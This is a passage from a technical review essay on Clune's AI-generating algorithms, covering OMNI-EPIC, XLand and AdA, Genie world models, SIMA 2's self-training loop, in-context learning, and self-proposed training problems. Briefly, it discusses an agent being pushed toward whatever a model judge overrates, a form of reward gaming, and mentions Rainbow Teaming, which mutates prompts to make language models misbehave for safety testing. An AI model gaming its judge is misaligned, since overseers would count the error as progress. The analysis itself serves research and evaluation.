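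*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. One language model reads a selection of earlier successes and failures from an archive and proposes a new task in words. Another writes the environment as a Python program, including the objects, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the program fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it. A further check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. A reinforcement learning agent then trains on a task that passes, starting from the agent that solved the most similar task, and separate generated code checks whether it succeeded.

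In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed on terrain with obstacles, the system proposed a version with fewer of them. The robot solved 16 tasks in that run and failed at six. Removing either the system's archive or its judgement of which tasks were interesting made the tasks significantly less varied.

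The system's main weakness is its heavy reliance on the language models being right. When 50 people compared the system's judgements of success with their own, they agreed only 72.7% of the time, so the archive probably contains a fair number of tasks that the robot never learned. The main measure of progress is also somewhat circular, because it extends Enhanced POET's count by including only tasks that a language model rates as interesting, and the system uses the same kind of judgement to choose its tasks. Faldor and colleagues trained a specialist for each task and give no evidence that the skills carry over to tasks outside the run. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would surely write better environments and make fewer mistakes in checking them.

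### Darwin-complete environments

No version of POET can invent chess, because its environments contain only terrain to walk on. Clune calls a way of describing environments "Darwin-complete" if it can express any possible learning environment. The name is modelled on "Turing-complete", which describes a system that can carry out any computation. Python is Darwin-complete in principle. OMNI-EPIC is not yet, because its programs have to run inside one physics simulator, but the OMNI-EPIC paper suggests letting it modify other simulators or write its own.

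Clune's first candidate was the Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that produces training data for a second network, the student. If the teacher is recurrent, it could in principle produce labelled pictures, opponents or whole virtual worlds. If $\phi$ stands for the teacher's weights and $w'(\phi)$ for the student's weights after training on the teacher's data, the outer loop makes the change

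$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - b\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{real}}\big(w'(\phi)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{real}}$ is the student's loss on real examples and $b$ is the step size. The teacher earns nothing for realism, only for what the student learns. In the MNIST experiment, which made learning four times faster, the generated pictures looked nothing like digits to a human eye, yet the student could read real handwriting afterwards. This is a success at a fixed target with a known score, though. It leaves the generator's reward open, because an open-ended teacher has no set of real examples to aim at.

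A space that contains every possible environment may be too large to search. Nearly all of those environments would be noisy, impossible to solve, or pointless, much as nearly all of AutoML-Zero's possible programs were useless. Clune raises this objection himself and suggests limiting the search to worlds with realistic physics, which would also make the skills learned there more relevant to our world. Another way to narrow the search is to generate worlds with a model trained on video.

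OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to narrow the search. Because the model has learned from human writing, it rarely generates noise. This makes the search feasible on a university laboratory's computers, but it may also keep the system close to tasks that people have already thought of. Faldor and colleagues looked online for the environments it had generated and found no copies. They expect that as the archive grows, later tasks could go well beyond human examples, but in their longest run, of 200 iterations, they skipped the training and assumed that the robot could learn every task.

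## Agents trained in generated worlds

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for each task it invents. Google DeepMind has instead mostly trained one agent in a very large number of generated worlds, then tested it in worlds it had never entered. At first, a program built these worlds from hand-made parts. More recently, a neural network has produced them one frame at a time.

### XLand

"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" (2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional virtual world. A program generates the landscape, places simple objects in it, and gives each player a goal combining relations such as holding an object, being near it or seeing another player. These combinations produce an enormous number of games, some competitive and some cooperative.

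Most random games are too easy or too hard to be useful practice, so the system tested candidate tasks and kept those on which the agent rarely did very well but still beat a simple control policy. POET's limits of 50 and 300 points served the same purpose, but XLand's thresholds changed during training. The system trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and copied the settings of the more successful ones.

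Each agent in the last of five generations trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks. These agents scored above zero on every generated test task except a handful that people could not do either. They could also play simple versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had written by hand and kept out of training. But the agents always received their goals in full, so a new game mostly required them to combine skills they already had.

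### Learning through activity alone

An agent that meets an unfamiliar rule has to learn during the task. In Clune's second kind of meta-learning, the agent learns through its network's activity while the weights stay frozen. The best-known version in reinforcement learning is RL² ("RL-squared"), which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016. The name refers to a slow reinforcement learning algorithm that produces a fast one.

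At each step $t$ the network receives the current observation $o_t$, as any agent does, and also its own previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed. It combines them with its earlier activity $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1};\, w)$$

The agent attempts the same task $K$ times. Its activity carries over from one attempt to the next, and the system resets it only when a new task begins. The outer loop adjusts the weights $w$ by ordinary reinforcement learning to increase the total reward from all the attempts, where $R_k$ is the reward from attempt $k$:

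$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\Big]$$

The T-maze gives 1 point for a correct guess and takes away 1 for a wrong one. If it also has a side exit that always gives 0.5, an agent with a single attempt should take the exit, since guessing averages 0. With three attempts at the same maze, taking the exit every time earns 1.5. Guessing once and remembering the result earns an average of 0 on the first attempt and 1 on each of the other two, for an average total of 2. The outer loop therefore favours weights that make the agent explore first and then use what it found, although nobody programmed it to explore.

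The networks of Duan and colleagues did about as well on simple gambling problems as algorithms that people had designed for those problems. They could also get through a maze faster on a second attempt by using what they had seen of it on the first.

### AdA

DeepMind applied this method on a large scale in "Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" (2023), which introduced an agent called AdA. A new version of XLand, with about $10^{40}$ possible tasks, added rules for transforming objects, so that two objects might turn into a third when they touch. The system can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent has to experiment, remember what happened and use it in the next attempt.

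AdA's memory is a Transformer that can use information from earlier attempts. Its curriculum uses methods like those in the previous section, such as repeating tasks on which the agent's estimated regret is high. Choosing tasks this way gave better results than choosing them at random.

The researchers compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both improved from one attempt to the next, and AdA adapted about as quickly as the people did. The comparison measured how fast they learned a new task, not how much experience they needed beforehand. The people had a lifetime of experience with objects, while AdA had practised for billions of steps in worlds with the same controls and kinds of object as the test.

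AdA adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a more varied set of training tasks. The largest Transformer had 265 million weights. Large networks learned much better if they first imitated a smaller trained agent.

AdA is a clear success for the second pillar, since the outer loop produced a network that learns new tasks quickly without human demonstrations or text. But people designed the architecture, the outer loop's learning rule, the method of choosing tasks and the building blocks of XLand. AdA was also tested only in XLand, whose simple shapes and rules cover very little of what a general agent would have to handle.

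### Worlds produced by a neural network

A world model removes the need to build each world out of parts. It is a network that predicts the next view $x_{t+1}$ from the earlier views and the player's actions:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\; a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

In this kind of world model, a network generates a new frame after each action the player takes. If the player bumps into a ball, the ball should start rolling, but no game engine calculates its motion, as Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains. Schmidhuber was describing world models by 1990, and a 2018 paper he wrote with David Ha popularised the term.

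Internet video is the obvious training material, but it doesn't record players' key presses. The first Genie model, which Bruce and colleagues published in 2024, infers actions from the video itself. One network compresses the change between frames into one of eight codes, and another predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes are far too few to describe a picture, so each comes to represent a common kind of change, such as moving left or jumping. A player can then choose codes as if they were buttons. The model learned from about 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform game video and generated roughly one small frame per second.

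*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to three-dimensional worlds with keyboard and mouse controls. The model compresses each frame into a shorter description, and a Transformer predicts the next description from the earlier ones and the latest action. A decoder then turns the prediction into a picture. The full model ran too slowly for live play, which required a faster version with poorer pictures. Genie 2 could correctly redraw things that came back into view, but it also made odd mistakes, such as adding a ghost to a garden while the player was doing nothing.

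| Model | Announced | Resolution | How long a world lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds in the published examples |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | A few minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 720p | About a minute |

Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* is the source for Genie 2's resolution, and it adds that Genie 2's worlds often broke down well before the minute was up. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025), Genie 3 was the first of these models to run in real time at full quality, at 24 frames per second. Its memory of what it had shown reached back about a minute. A player could change the weather or add a character by typing a request. However, the agent could perform only a limited range of actions, and the model had difficulty simulating several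 independent agents in one world.

Genie 4 generates sound and lets users edit a world while they are in it. Google released it to selected testers in October 2026, then to some paying subscribers and to developers in November. Its resolution is 720p (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports up to two minutes of consistency, double Genie 3's limit. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page puts continuous interaction at around a minute and warns that objects and details can drift, especially in longer sessions. Genie 4's worlds seem more realistic and easier to control than earlier generated worlds, but it is unclear whether they last longer.

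Generating a world for a long time is hard because each frame depends on the ones before it, so an error can persist and lead to others. Suppose every frame has the same small, independent chance of introducing an error that ruins the world. A minute at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames, so for 90% of worlds to survive a minute, the chance of a ruinous error must be about 1 in 14,000 per frame. At that rate, only 35% of worlds would survive for ten minutes and 0.2% for an hour. Real errors are not independent and some may correct themselves, but long tasks still require much greater reliability than short ones.

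### An agent that trains on its own attempts

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested whether an agent could learn inside Genie 3. The agent, also called SIMA 2, receives the screen image and produces key presses and mouse movements, much as a human player does. It is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast relative of Google's main language models. The team first trained it to imitate recorded human play, mixing in some of Gemini's usual training data so that it would keep its other abilities. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

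This training made a large difference. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks across ten training environments, and the more capable Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players. But SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original Flash-Lite on a mathematics test and nearly 20% lower on a science test. The team calls such losses minor, which seems to understate them.

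For an unfamiliar world, the team replaced human teaching with a loop of three Gemini models:

1. A task setter looks at the current situation and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A reward model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the process repeats.

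The reward model follows written instructions for judging whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. The researchers adjusted these instructions on a small set of attempts until the scores matched people's judgements of which attempt in a pair was better. The task setter can also use the agent's results to choose more tasks of the kind the agent fails.

They first tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from SIMA 2's training. To isolate the effect of practice, they used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At first, SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 points on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours.

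In a second experiment, the task setter chose what to practise, concentrating on skills that help a player progress. The team then gave the trained agent instructions by hand. Within an hour of play, the agent had built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

### The test inside Genie 3

The researchers prepared a set of photorealistic worlds for Genie 3, with tasks that mostly involved finding and reaching something. SIMA 2 practised only in the urban worlds, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The researchers kept the natural worlds for testing, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom.

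| Worlds | Used for practice | Result compared with the original SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | Yes | Higher scores on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more |
| Natural | No | Higher scores on most tasks |

A gain of 25 points is large when 50 counts as success. The improvement on natural worlds matters more, because the agent could not have memorised those worlds. The paper does not give the number of tasks or the amount of computation used in training, so the reliability and efficiency of the improvement are hard to judge.

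The only baseline is SIMA 2 before this practice. The Genie 3 tasks have no human score, and SIMA 2 was not compared with an agent that had the same amount of practice in an ordinary video game. That comparison would help show whether agents learn anything in generated worlds that they would not learn in existing games. Some of the gain may also come from getting used to how Genie 3 responds to the controls, which would help in both urban and natural worlds.

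The SIMA Team, which includes Clune, presents the experiment as a first step towards his idea of learning in a Darwin-complete space of environments. The team also claims that Genie has achieved the goal of a universal world model, which would provide such a space. This overstates what Genie 3 can do, because it cannot yet sustain a long game, handle a crowd of independent agents or reliably display readable text.

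The experiment also left out much of what an environment generator would have to do. The researchers fixed the sets of worlds in advance, and no algorithm invented harder ones as SIMA 2 improved. POET did choose new environments as its agents improved, but those environments were far simpler. Genie 3 can generate a very large space of worlds, but it still needs a search process to choose which ones are worth training in.

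### Can a model be trusted to give the reward?

A program that runs a game can check whether the player has collected ten berries because it records the count. A Genie world consists only of images, so a model has to judge from them what happened. OMNI-EPIC's automated judgements of success often differed from people's. SIMA 2's judge is a newer model and may be much better, but the paper does not report how often its judgements match people's.

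Errors by the judge do the most harm when a skill is new. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, then out of 100 attempts the judge accepts 9 successes and 9 failures, so half the attempts it accepts are failures. Once the agent succeeds half the time, the judge accepts 45 successes and only 5 failures. An agent that starts with some ability can therefore learn from a judge that would mislead a complete beginner.

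Training can also push an agent towards whatever the judge overrates, such as stopping near an object in a way that looks purposeful on video. The same judge supplied the training scores and measured the improvement in Genie 3, so this kind of error would be counted as progress. The task setter, the agent and the judge are all Gemini models, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. The shelter in ASKA is better evidence that the method works, because the game determined whether the agent had the materials and had built it.

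### Errors in the simulated world

An agent could learn false lessons from Genie's errors. For example, if objects sometimes vanish when out of view, it may learn not to go back for them. The test in natural worlds could not detect this problem, because Genie 3 generated those worlds too and probably made similar mistakes in them. A better test would train the agent in Genie and then measure its performance in a conventional game or on a robot.

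There is some evidence of transfer in the other direction. SIMA 2 trained only in conventional games and research environments, yet it could find its way around many of Genie 3's photorealistic worlds without practising there first, so its skills are not tied to one style of graphics. Whether skills learned in generated worlds work outside them is a separate question, and it matters more if those worlds are to replace other training. Google DeepMind is now experimenting with Genie 4 as a simulator for robotics and lists training agents such as SIMA among its possible future uses.

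Navigation is probably the easiest skill to learn from an imperfect simulation, because small errors in how things move rarely change which way to walk. Pouring a drink or repairing an engine would depend much more on exact physics.

### How much of the agent came from the loop

AdA began with random weights and no knowledge of language. SIMA 2 started with knowledge of things like lollipops and sweet shops, and had already learned from human players how to move. That knowledge is much of why the loop works, since the judge has no good attempts to select if the agent never succeeds. The experiment therefore shows that a capable agent can extend its skills without further human demonstrations, which is a much weaker result than learning to act from scratch. The loop also depends on human data through Gemini, which chooses the tasks and scores the attempts.

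The loop trained SIMA 2 in generated worlds but changed only the agent's weights, as ordinary training does. People had chosen its architecture and learning rule. The agent became better at its tasks, but the SIMA Team did not test whether it also became faster at learning new ones. AdA did learn how to learn, which was the purpose of its outer loop, but its world was made of hand-designed parts.

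An obvious next step would be to train an agent like AdA in worlds like Genie's. The agent would have to try the same task several times and remember each attempt. But a Genie 4 session lasts only about a minute, and SIMA 2 keeps a short record of what it has seen so it can respond quickly. By comparison, building the shelter in ASKA took up to an hour of play in a world that stayed the same throughout.

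## Large language models as a test of the thesis

SIMA 2 started from Gemini, a large language model. Such models are the most general AI systems yet built. As of late 2026, the strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Large language models did not come from an AI-generating algorithm. People designed the Transformer and the optimisers that train it, and people wrote the text it learns from. As far as outsiders know, automated search has contributed only small details to the leading models. This seems to support the manual path, but supporters of Clune's proposal can also cite language models as evidence, because the models learn a great deal that nobody designed.

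### The case that language models undercut the proposal

Clune argued that the manual path needed too many parts. A GPT-style model uses perhaps ten of the several dozen parts in his table, including attention, skip connections (which let a signal bypass a layer), normalisation, good starting weights and the Adam optimiser. The table also lists causal reasoning, planning, theory of mind and models of the world. Language models now show some ability in all of these areas, although nobody built a separate module for any of them.

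Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much individual blocks contributed. According to earlier research, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues swapped components one at a time in small networks, most changes saved less than a factor of two. Only two improvements mattered more as models grew. One was replacing the LSTM, an older recurrent network, with the Transformer. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule, which trains a model on more text for its size. Extrapolated to the computation of 2023, these two saved factors of 352 and 3.7, out of a total of 3,360 that the researchers could account for. On a logarithmic scale, that is

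$$\frac{\log(352\times 3.7)}{\log 3360} \approx 88\%$$

This makes the list of essential inventions look very short. But the largest Transformers in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes tested, and its result is still well below 22,000. The comparison also starts from the LSTM, which already contained decades of human ideas, and the Transformer itself combines several building blocks.

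One of the measurements supports Clune's warning that blocks interact. Multiplying the savings from the separate changes predicts a factor of 21.7, but the changes together saved a factor of only 7.9. The interactions were not bad enough to stop people from combining the blocks.

The other problem for the proposal is that the training tasks came from human text. In 2019 Clune called AI-GAs "a bet on learning in simulated worlds", but text was a good enough substitute for those worlds to produce very general systems. Training on it also took a tiny fraction of the computation that Cotra estimated for evolution.

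Clune expected hand-built systems to lead at first, so their success doesn't contradict his forecast. But his main reason for doubting the manual path now looks much weaker.

### The case that they vindicate it

In language processing, as in computer vision, learned components replaced designed ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) recounts how researchers first fed learned word representations into networks designed for each task, then fine-tuned one general network on thousands of examples per task. GPT-3, the model introduced in the paper, often needed no fine-tuning.

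GPT-3 also showed in-context learning on a large scale. Given between 10 and 100 worked examples in its input, it could often continue with new cases of the same task, while its 175 billion weights stayed fixed. Brown and colleagues describe this as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. The training loss explains how one could produce the other:

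$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\,w)$$

The model predicts each word $x_t$ from the words before it. If a page lists English words with their French translations, the early pairs help to predict the later ones. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that let the model pick up a pattern from the text so far, much as the outer loop of RL² favours weights that make the agent explore. RL² was designed to produce a learner, whereas pretraining optimises only for good predictions.

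Clune predicted that a slow and wasteful outer loop could produce a learner that needs very few examples. GPT-3 fits that description fairly well, though the examples often added little. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so it had most of the skill before the inner loop had any examples to learn from. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones, but GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of logical inference even with examples.

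Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks or recognises tasks from its training. The vindication argument depends heavily on the answer, because a model that only looks up a stored skill has not acquired a learning algorithm.

### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

A Transformer can certainly contain a learning algorithm. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this for a simplified attention layer. Suppose the input contains $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, and the task is to find weights $W$ so that $Wx_i$ is close to $y_i$. Starting from $W=0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error with step size $\eta$ gives this prediction for a new input $x$:

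$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

An attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier answers, weighting each in proportion to how well its input matches the new one.

Given two examples of the rule "double it", (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a step size of 0.4, one step of gradient descent changes $W$ from 0 to 2 and so predicts 6 for a new input of 3. The attention layer computes $0.2 \times (2\times 3 + 4\times 6)$, also 6, without storing $W$. With a step size of 0.2, one layer would predict 3, and a second layer, acting as a second step, would reach 4.5.

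To check whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained a single attention layer on random linear problems with ten inputs and ten examples each, never using the same problem twice. The layer's error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, even when the inputs were on a different scale from those in training. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent because they also learned to rescale the data between steps.

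Nobody programmed these networks to use gradient descent, so the outer loop had produced a learning rule, although a known one. However, the researchers had left out the softmax step that real attention layers use and trained only on regression problems. They expected their result to explain a limited part of how larger Transformers learn.

### How many tasks it takes

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) wanted a learning algorithm that would work on unfamiliar data, not just on one family of linear problems. They made many tasks from the MNIST digits, each with its own random matrix for scrambling the pixels of every picture and its own shuffling of the labels. In each task, the Transformer had to work out the labels from the examples it had seen so far.

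When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them, and further examples did not help. With more tasks, it learned to identify which training task it was facing. It needed at least 8,192 tasks to learn a method that also worked on new ones. After training on the altered digits, it received 99 labelled examples from other data sets and had to classify a hundredth example. Guessing would score about 10% on the image tests.

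| Test data | Transformer, in context | Gradient descent | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 74% | 70% | 54% |
| Clothes (Fashion MNIST) | 62% | 51% | 48% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53% | 38% | 36% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 10% | 11% |

The learned algorithm beat gradient descent on all five datasets, which is impressive for a network trained only on scrambled digits. It was still nearly useless on photographs and house numbers, and a rival method with more hand-designed structure did slightly better on every dataset. People supplied the architecture, the outer loop and the method for generating tasks, so the network learned only the learning algorithm.

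Later work helps explain why the number of tasks matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports on networks trained to continue sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The networks memorised the chains when there were few of them, but with enough chains they went straight to a general method of counting how often one state had followed another in the sequence so far. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such results as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because a table of memorised tasks predicts the training data better but becomes more complex as the tasks multiply.

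If this carries over to language models, the internet served as an environment generator by supplying a huge variety of small tasks. The mix of tasks would matter as well as the number. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that training data with many extreme cases helps a model select the right task in unfamiliar conditions but makes it generalise worse, especially from few examples. Nobody chose the internet's mix of tasks with this trade-off in mind, so a generator designed around it might produce a better learner.

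### How far real language models work this way

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) made the stronger claim that GPT models perform a hidden form of fine-tuning when they read examples. It found that in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning behaved similarly on real language tasks.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disputed this. They pointed out that the networks in the gradient-descent experiments had trained only on sequences of solved problems, whereas language models train on ordinary text. In a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, but real matrices have far fewer zeros.

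Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the same eight news stories came in a different order. This rules out an exact match with this form of gradient descent. Real models may still do something similar as one part of a messier process, which is close to what von Oswald and colleagues had expected.

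In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that reading a text has the same effect on a Transformer block's output as a small temporary change to its weights. This weakens Byrnes's objection that GPT-3's weights stay fixed while people keep changing what they know. But the equivalence holds for any text, including text that teaches the model nothing useful, so it doesn't show that the temporary change improves the model.

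The important question for Clune's thesis is whether the model can learn something that was not already in its weights, and it hardly matters whether the inner algorithm is gradient descent. There is evidence both for and against such learning. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reviews experiments in which a direction in a model's internal activity encoded the task, largely regardless of which examples were in the prompt. This suggests that the examples often just select a stored skill.

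Tests with reversed labels suggest that large models can learn from context rather than merely recognise familiar tasks. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples that labelled happy texts "negative" and unhappy ones "positive". A model that merely recognised the task would keep giving the usual labels. On film reviews, small models kept the usual labels, while large ones often followed the examples. Models frequently switched between the two behaviours during pretraining, so the ability to learn from context is less stable than a single final score would suggest.

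*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 also got better at learning within a single input. Given a series of small prediction problems, it did better on the last than on the first, apparently because its starting assumptions had moved towards what was typical of the series.

Large models therefore seem to do some real learning in context as well as a lot of recognition. This supports the second pillar, but less directly than DiscoRL, whose rule can train a new agent from random weights. In-context learning relies on the model's earlier training, and the model loses what it learned from a text once that text is no longer in the input.

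### Language models as a shortcut

Clune himself thinks language models and AI-GAs complement each other. By 2023 he had added a fourth pillar to the proposal, pretraining on human data, which he regards as an optional way to speed up the other three. He considered GPT's ability to meta-learn one of the great surprises of the approach, but doubted that human data alone would be enough. Nobody knows how to cure cancer, for example, so a model probably can't learn it from what people have written and would have to run experiments. The abstract of his 2025 Schwartz Reisman Institute talk, *Open-ended and AI-generating algorithms in the era of foundation models*, presents such models as a new opportunity to pursue his original goal. ASI-Arch and OMNI-EPIC already use them to narrow searches that would otherwise be too large.

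Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argue in "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (2024) that models also need open-ended search to get beyond human knowledge. They call a system open-ended to an observer if it keeps producing things that the observer can't yet predict but could learn to predict by seeing more of its history. Television static fails this test because watching more of it never makes it easier to predict. A model trained on a fixed body of text fails because it eventually stops surprising the observer. They propose combining such a model, which supplies human knowledge, with open-ended search, which supplies new problems.

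David Silver and Richard Sutton reached a related conclusion in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expected progress from human data to slow as the best of it ran out, and wanted agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their main example was AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to identify the correct ones.

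The mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest that AI can go beyond existing human knowledge. They do not show that training on human text is enough for this, because today's leading models also learn by reinforcement learning. They also do not show that Clune's full proposal is necessary. Silver and Sutton call for AI to learn more from experience, which can come from the real world or from a proof checker that people wrote. They do not require an algorithm to invent the environments or redesign the learner.

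Developers of commercial models have already used some methods that search for new training tasks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes Rainbow Teaming, which keeps an archive of varied prompts that make a language model misbehave and mutates them to find more. Meta used it to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. But people chose the categories of misbehaviour that the archive had to cover.

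### Models that set their own problems

"Absolute Zero" (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test of whether a language model can improve by practising on problems it has written itself. One model proposed problems about short Python programs and then solved them. Each problem involved predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. A computer ran the programs to check the answers, so no person or model had to judge them.

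If the solver succeeded on a proportion $p$ of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } 0<p<1 \\ 0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1\end{cases}$$

The proposer earned a reward of 0.9 for a problem that the solver got right one time in ten, and 0.5 for one that it got right half the time. The learnability score $p(1-p)$ would have been higher for the second problem. This reward therefore pushes the proposer towards the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes get right.

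The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that already specialised in code. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although this training used only programming tasks. It scored slightly higher than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points with three billion parameters, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with fourteen billion.

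The transfer to mathematics is the most interesting result, but Qwen's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, so practice may mainly have improved its use of what it had already learned. In "Spurious Rewards" (2025), Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards could considerably improve a related Qwen model's mathematics scores. The name "Absolute Zero" is also an exaggeration. The model practised without human-made problems, but it started from human text, and people designed the three types of problem, the reward and the network.

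Answers are harder to check outside programming. "R-Zero" (2025) had one copy of a model write mathematics problems for another and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The model improved, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. More training of this kind could eventually teach a model to repeat its own mistakes.

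By July 2026, there was enough work on self-improving models that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treated training on self-generated data as its own branch. The paper connects the checking problem to EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO's success depended heavily on a person who interpreted the results and threw out the bad rules. Ren and colleagues think current systems still need better ways to automate this work.

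### Can the thesis be tested?

Clune argues that if general AI needs hundreds of building blocks, a search will find and combine them faster than people can. He also writes that if it needs only a few, "true unification would validate" the AI-GA approach, because such a system would learn everything else from a few simple principles. Almost any success could therefore count in his favour. Clune also concedes that it will often be hard to tell which path a project belongs to.

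Brown and colleagues call pretraining the outer loop, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts pretraining in the inner loop and the human decisions about each training phase in the outer one. It calls the whole pipeline "a static form of metalearning", since later phases never change earlier ones. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they make the same system look like a success for different paths, so the vocabulary of loops doesn't settle which path large language models support.

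A defender can reply that Clune was proposing more a research programme than a hypothesis. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists should judge such a programme by whether it keeps leading to new discoveries or its supporters only adjust it to explain other people's discoveries. By that standard AI-GAs have done fairly well. Work in this tradition produced POET, OMNI and ANML, and Kirsch and colleagues cite Clune's paper among the precedents for generating tasks. Adding a fourth pillar after GPT-3 looks more like an adjustment, although the 2019 paper had already suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet.

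This is a good defence of funding the research, but it does not support the prediction that AI-GAs will probably produce general AI first. That prediction needs to be tested against observations that could count against it.

The most direct test would repeat the measurements of Gundlach and colleagues on a future leading model. Researchers would replace each part found by a machine with the best human-designed alternative and measure how much more computation the model needs to reach the same performance. A factor of several hundred, like the one Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the Transformer over the LSTM, would be strong evidence for Clune's path. An increase of a few per cent would favour the manual path, especially if the advantage did not grow with scale. Published gains from architecture search have so far been much closer to a few per cent.

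Training tasks allow a similar comparison. If models keep improving when trained on problems they generate, even after more human-made problems have stopped helping, the third pillar provides something that human data can't. If they level off at about the same point, generated problems are only a convenient substitute. The strongest confirmation of the thesis would be a general system that had never learned from human data. AdA is probably the closest so far, but it can act only in XLand.

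These tests would be less informative about a system designed by AI agents that work as human researchers do, inventing building blocks one at a time and then combining them. Clune's definition would count that as an AI-GA if the process were automatic enough, even though he expected the same method to be too slow when people used it.

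## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that rewrite their own code

A system that designs learning algorithms could in principle redesign itself. In 2003 Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, gave this idea its strictest form: a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its goal, which is a utility function chosen by the user. A part called the proof searcher works systematically through possible proofs. Before the program may switch to new code, it has to prove that

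$$U(\text{switch now}) > U(\text{keep searching})$$

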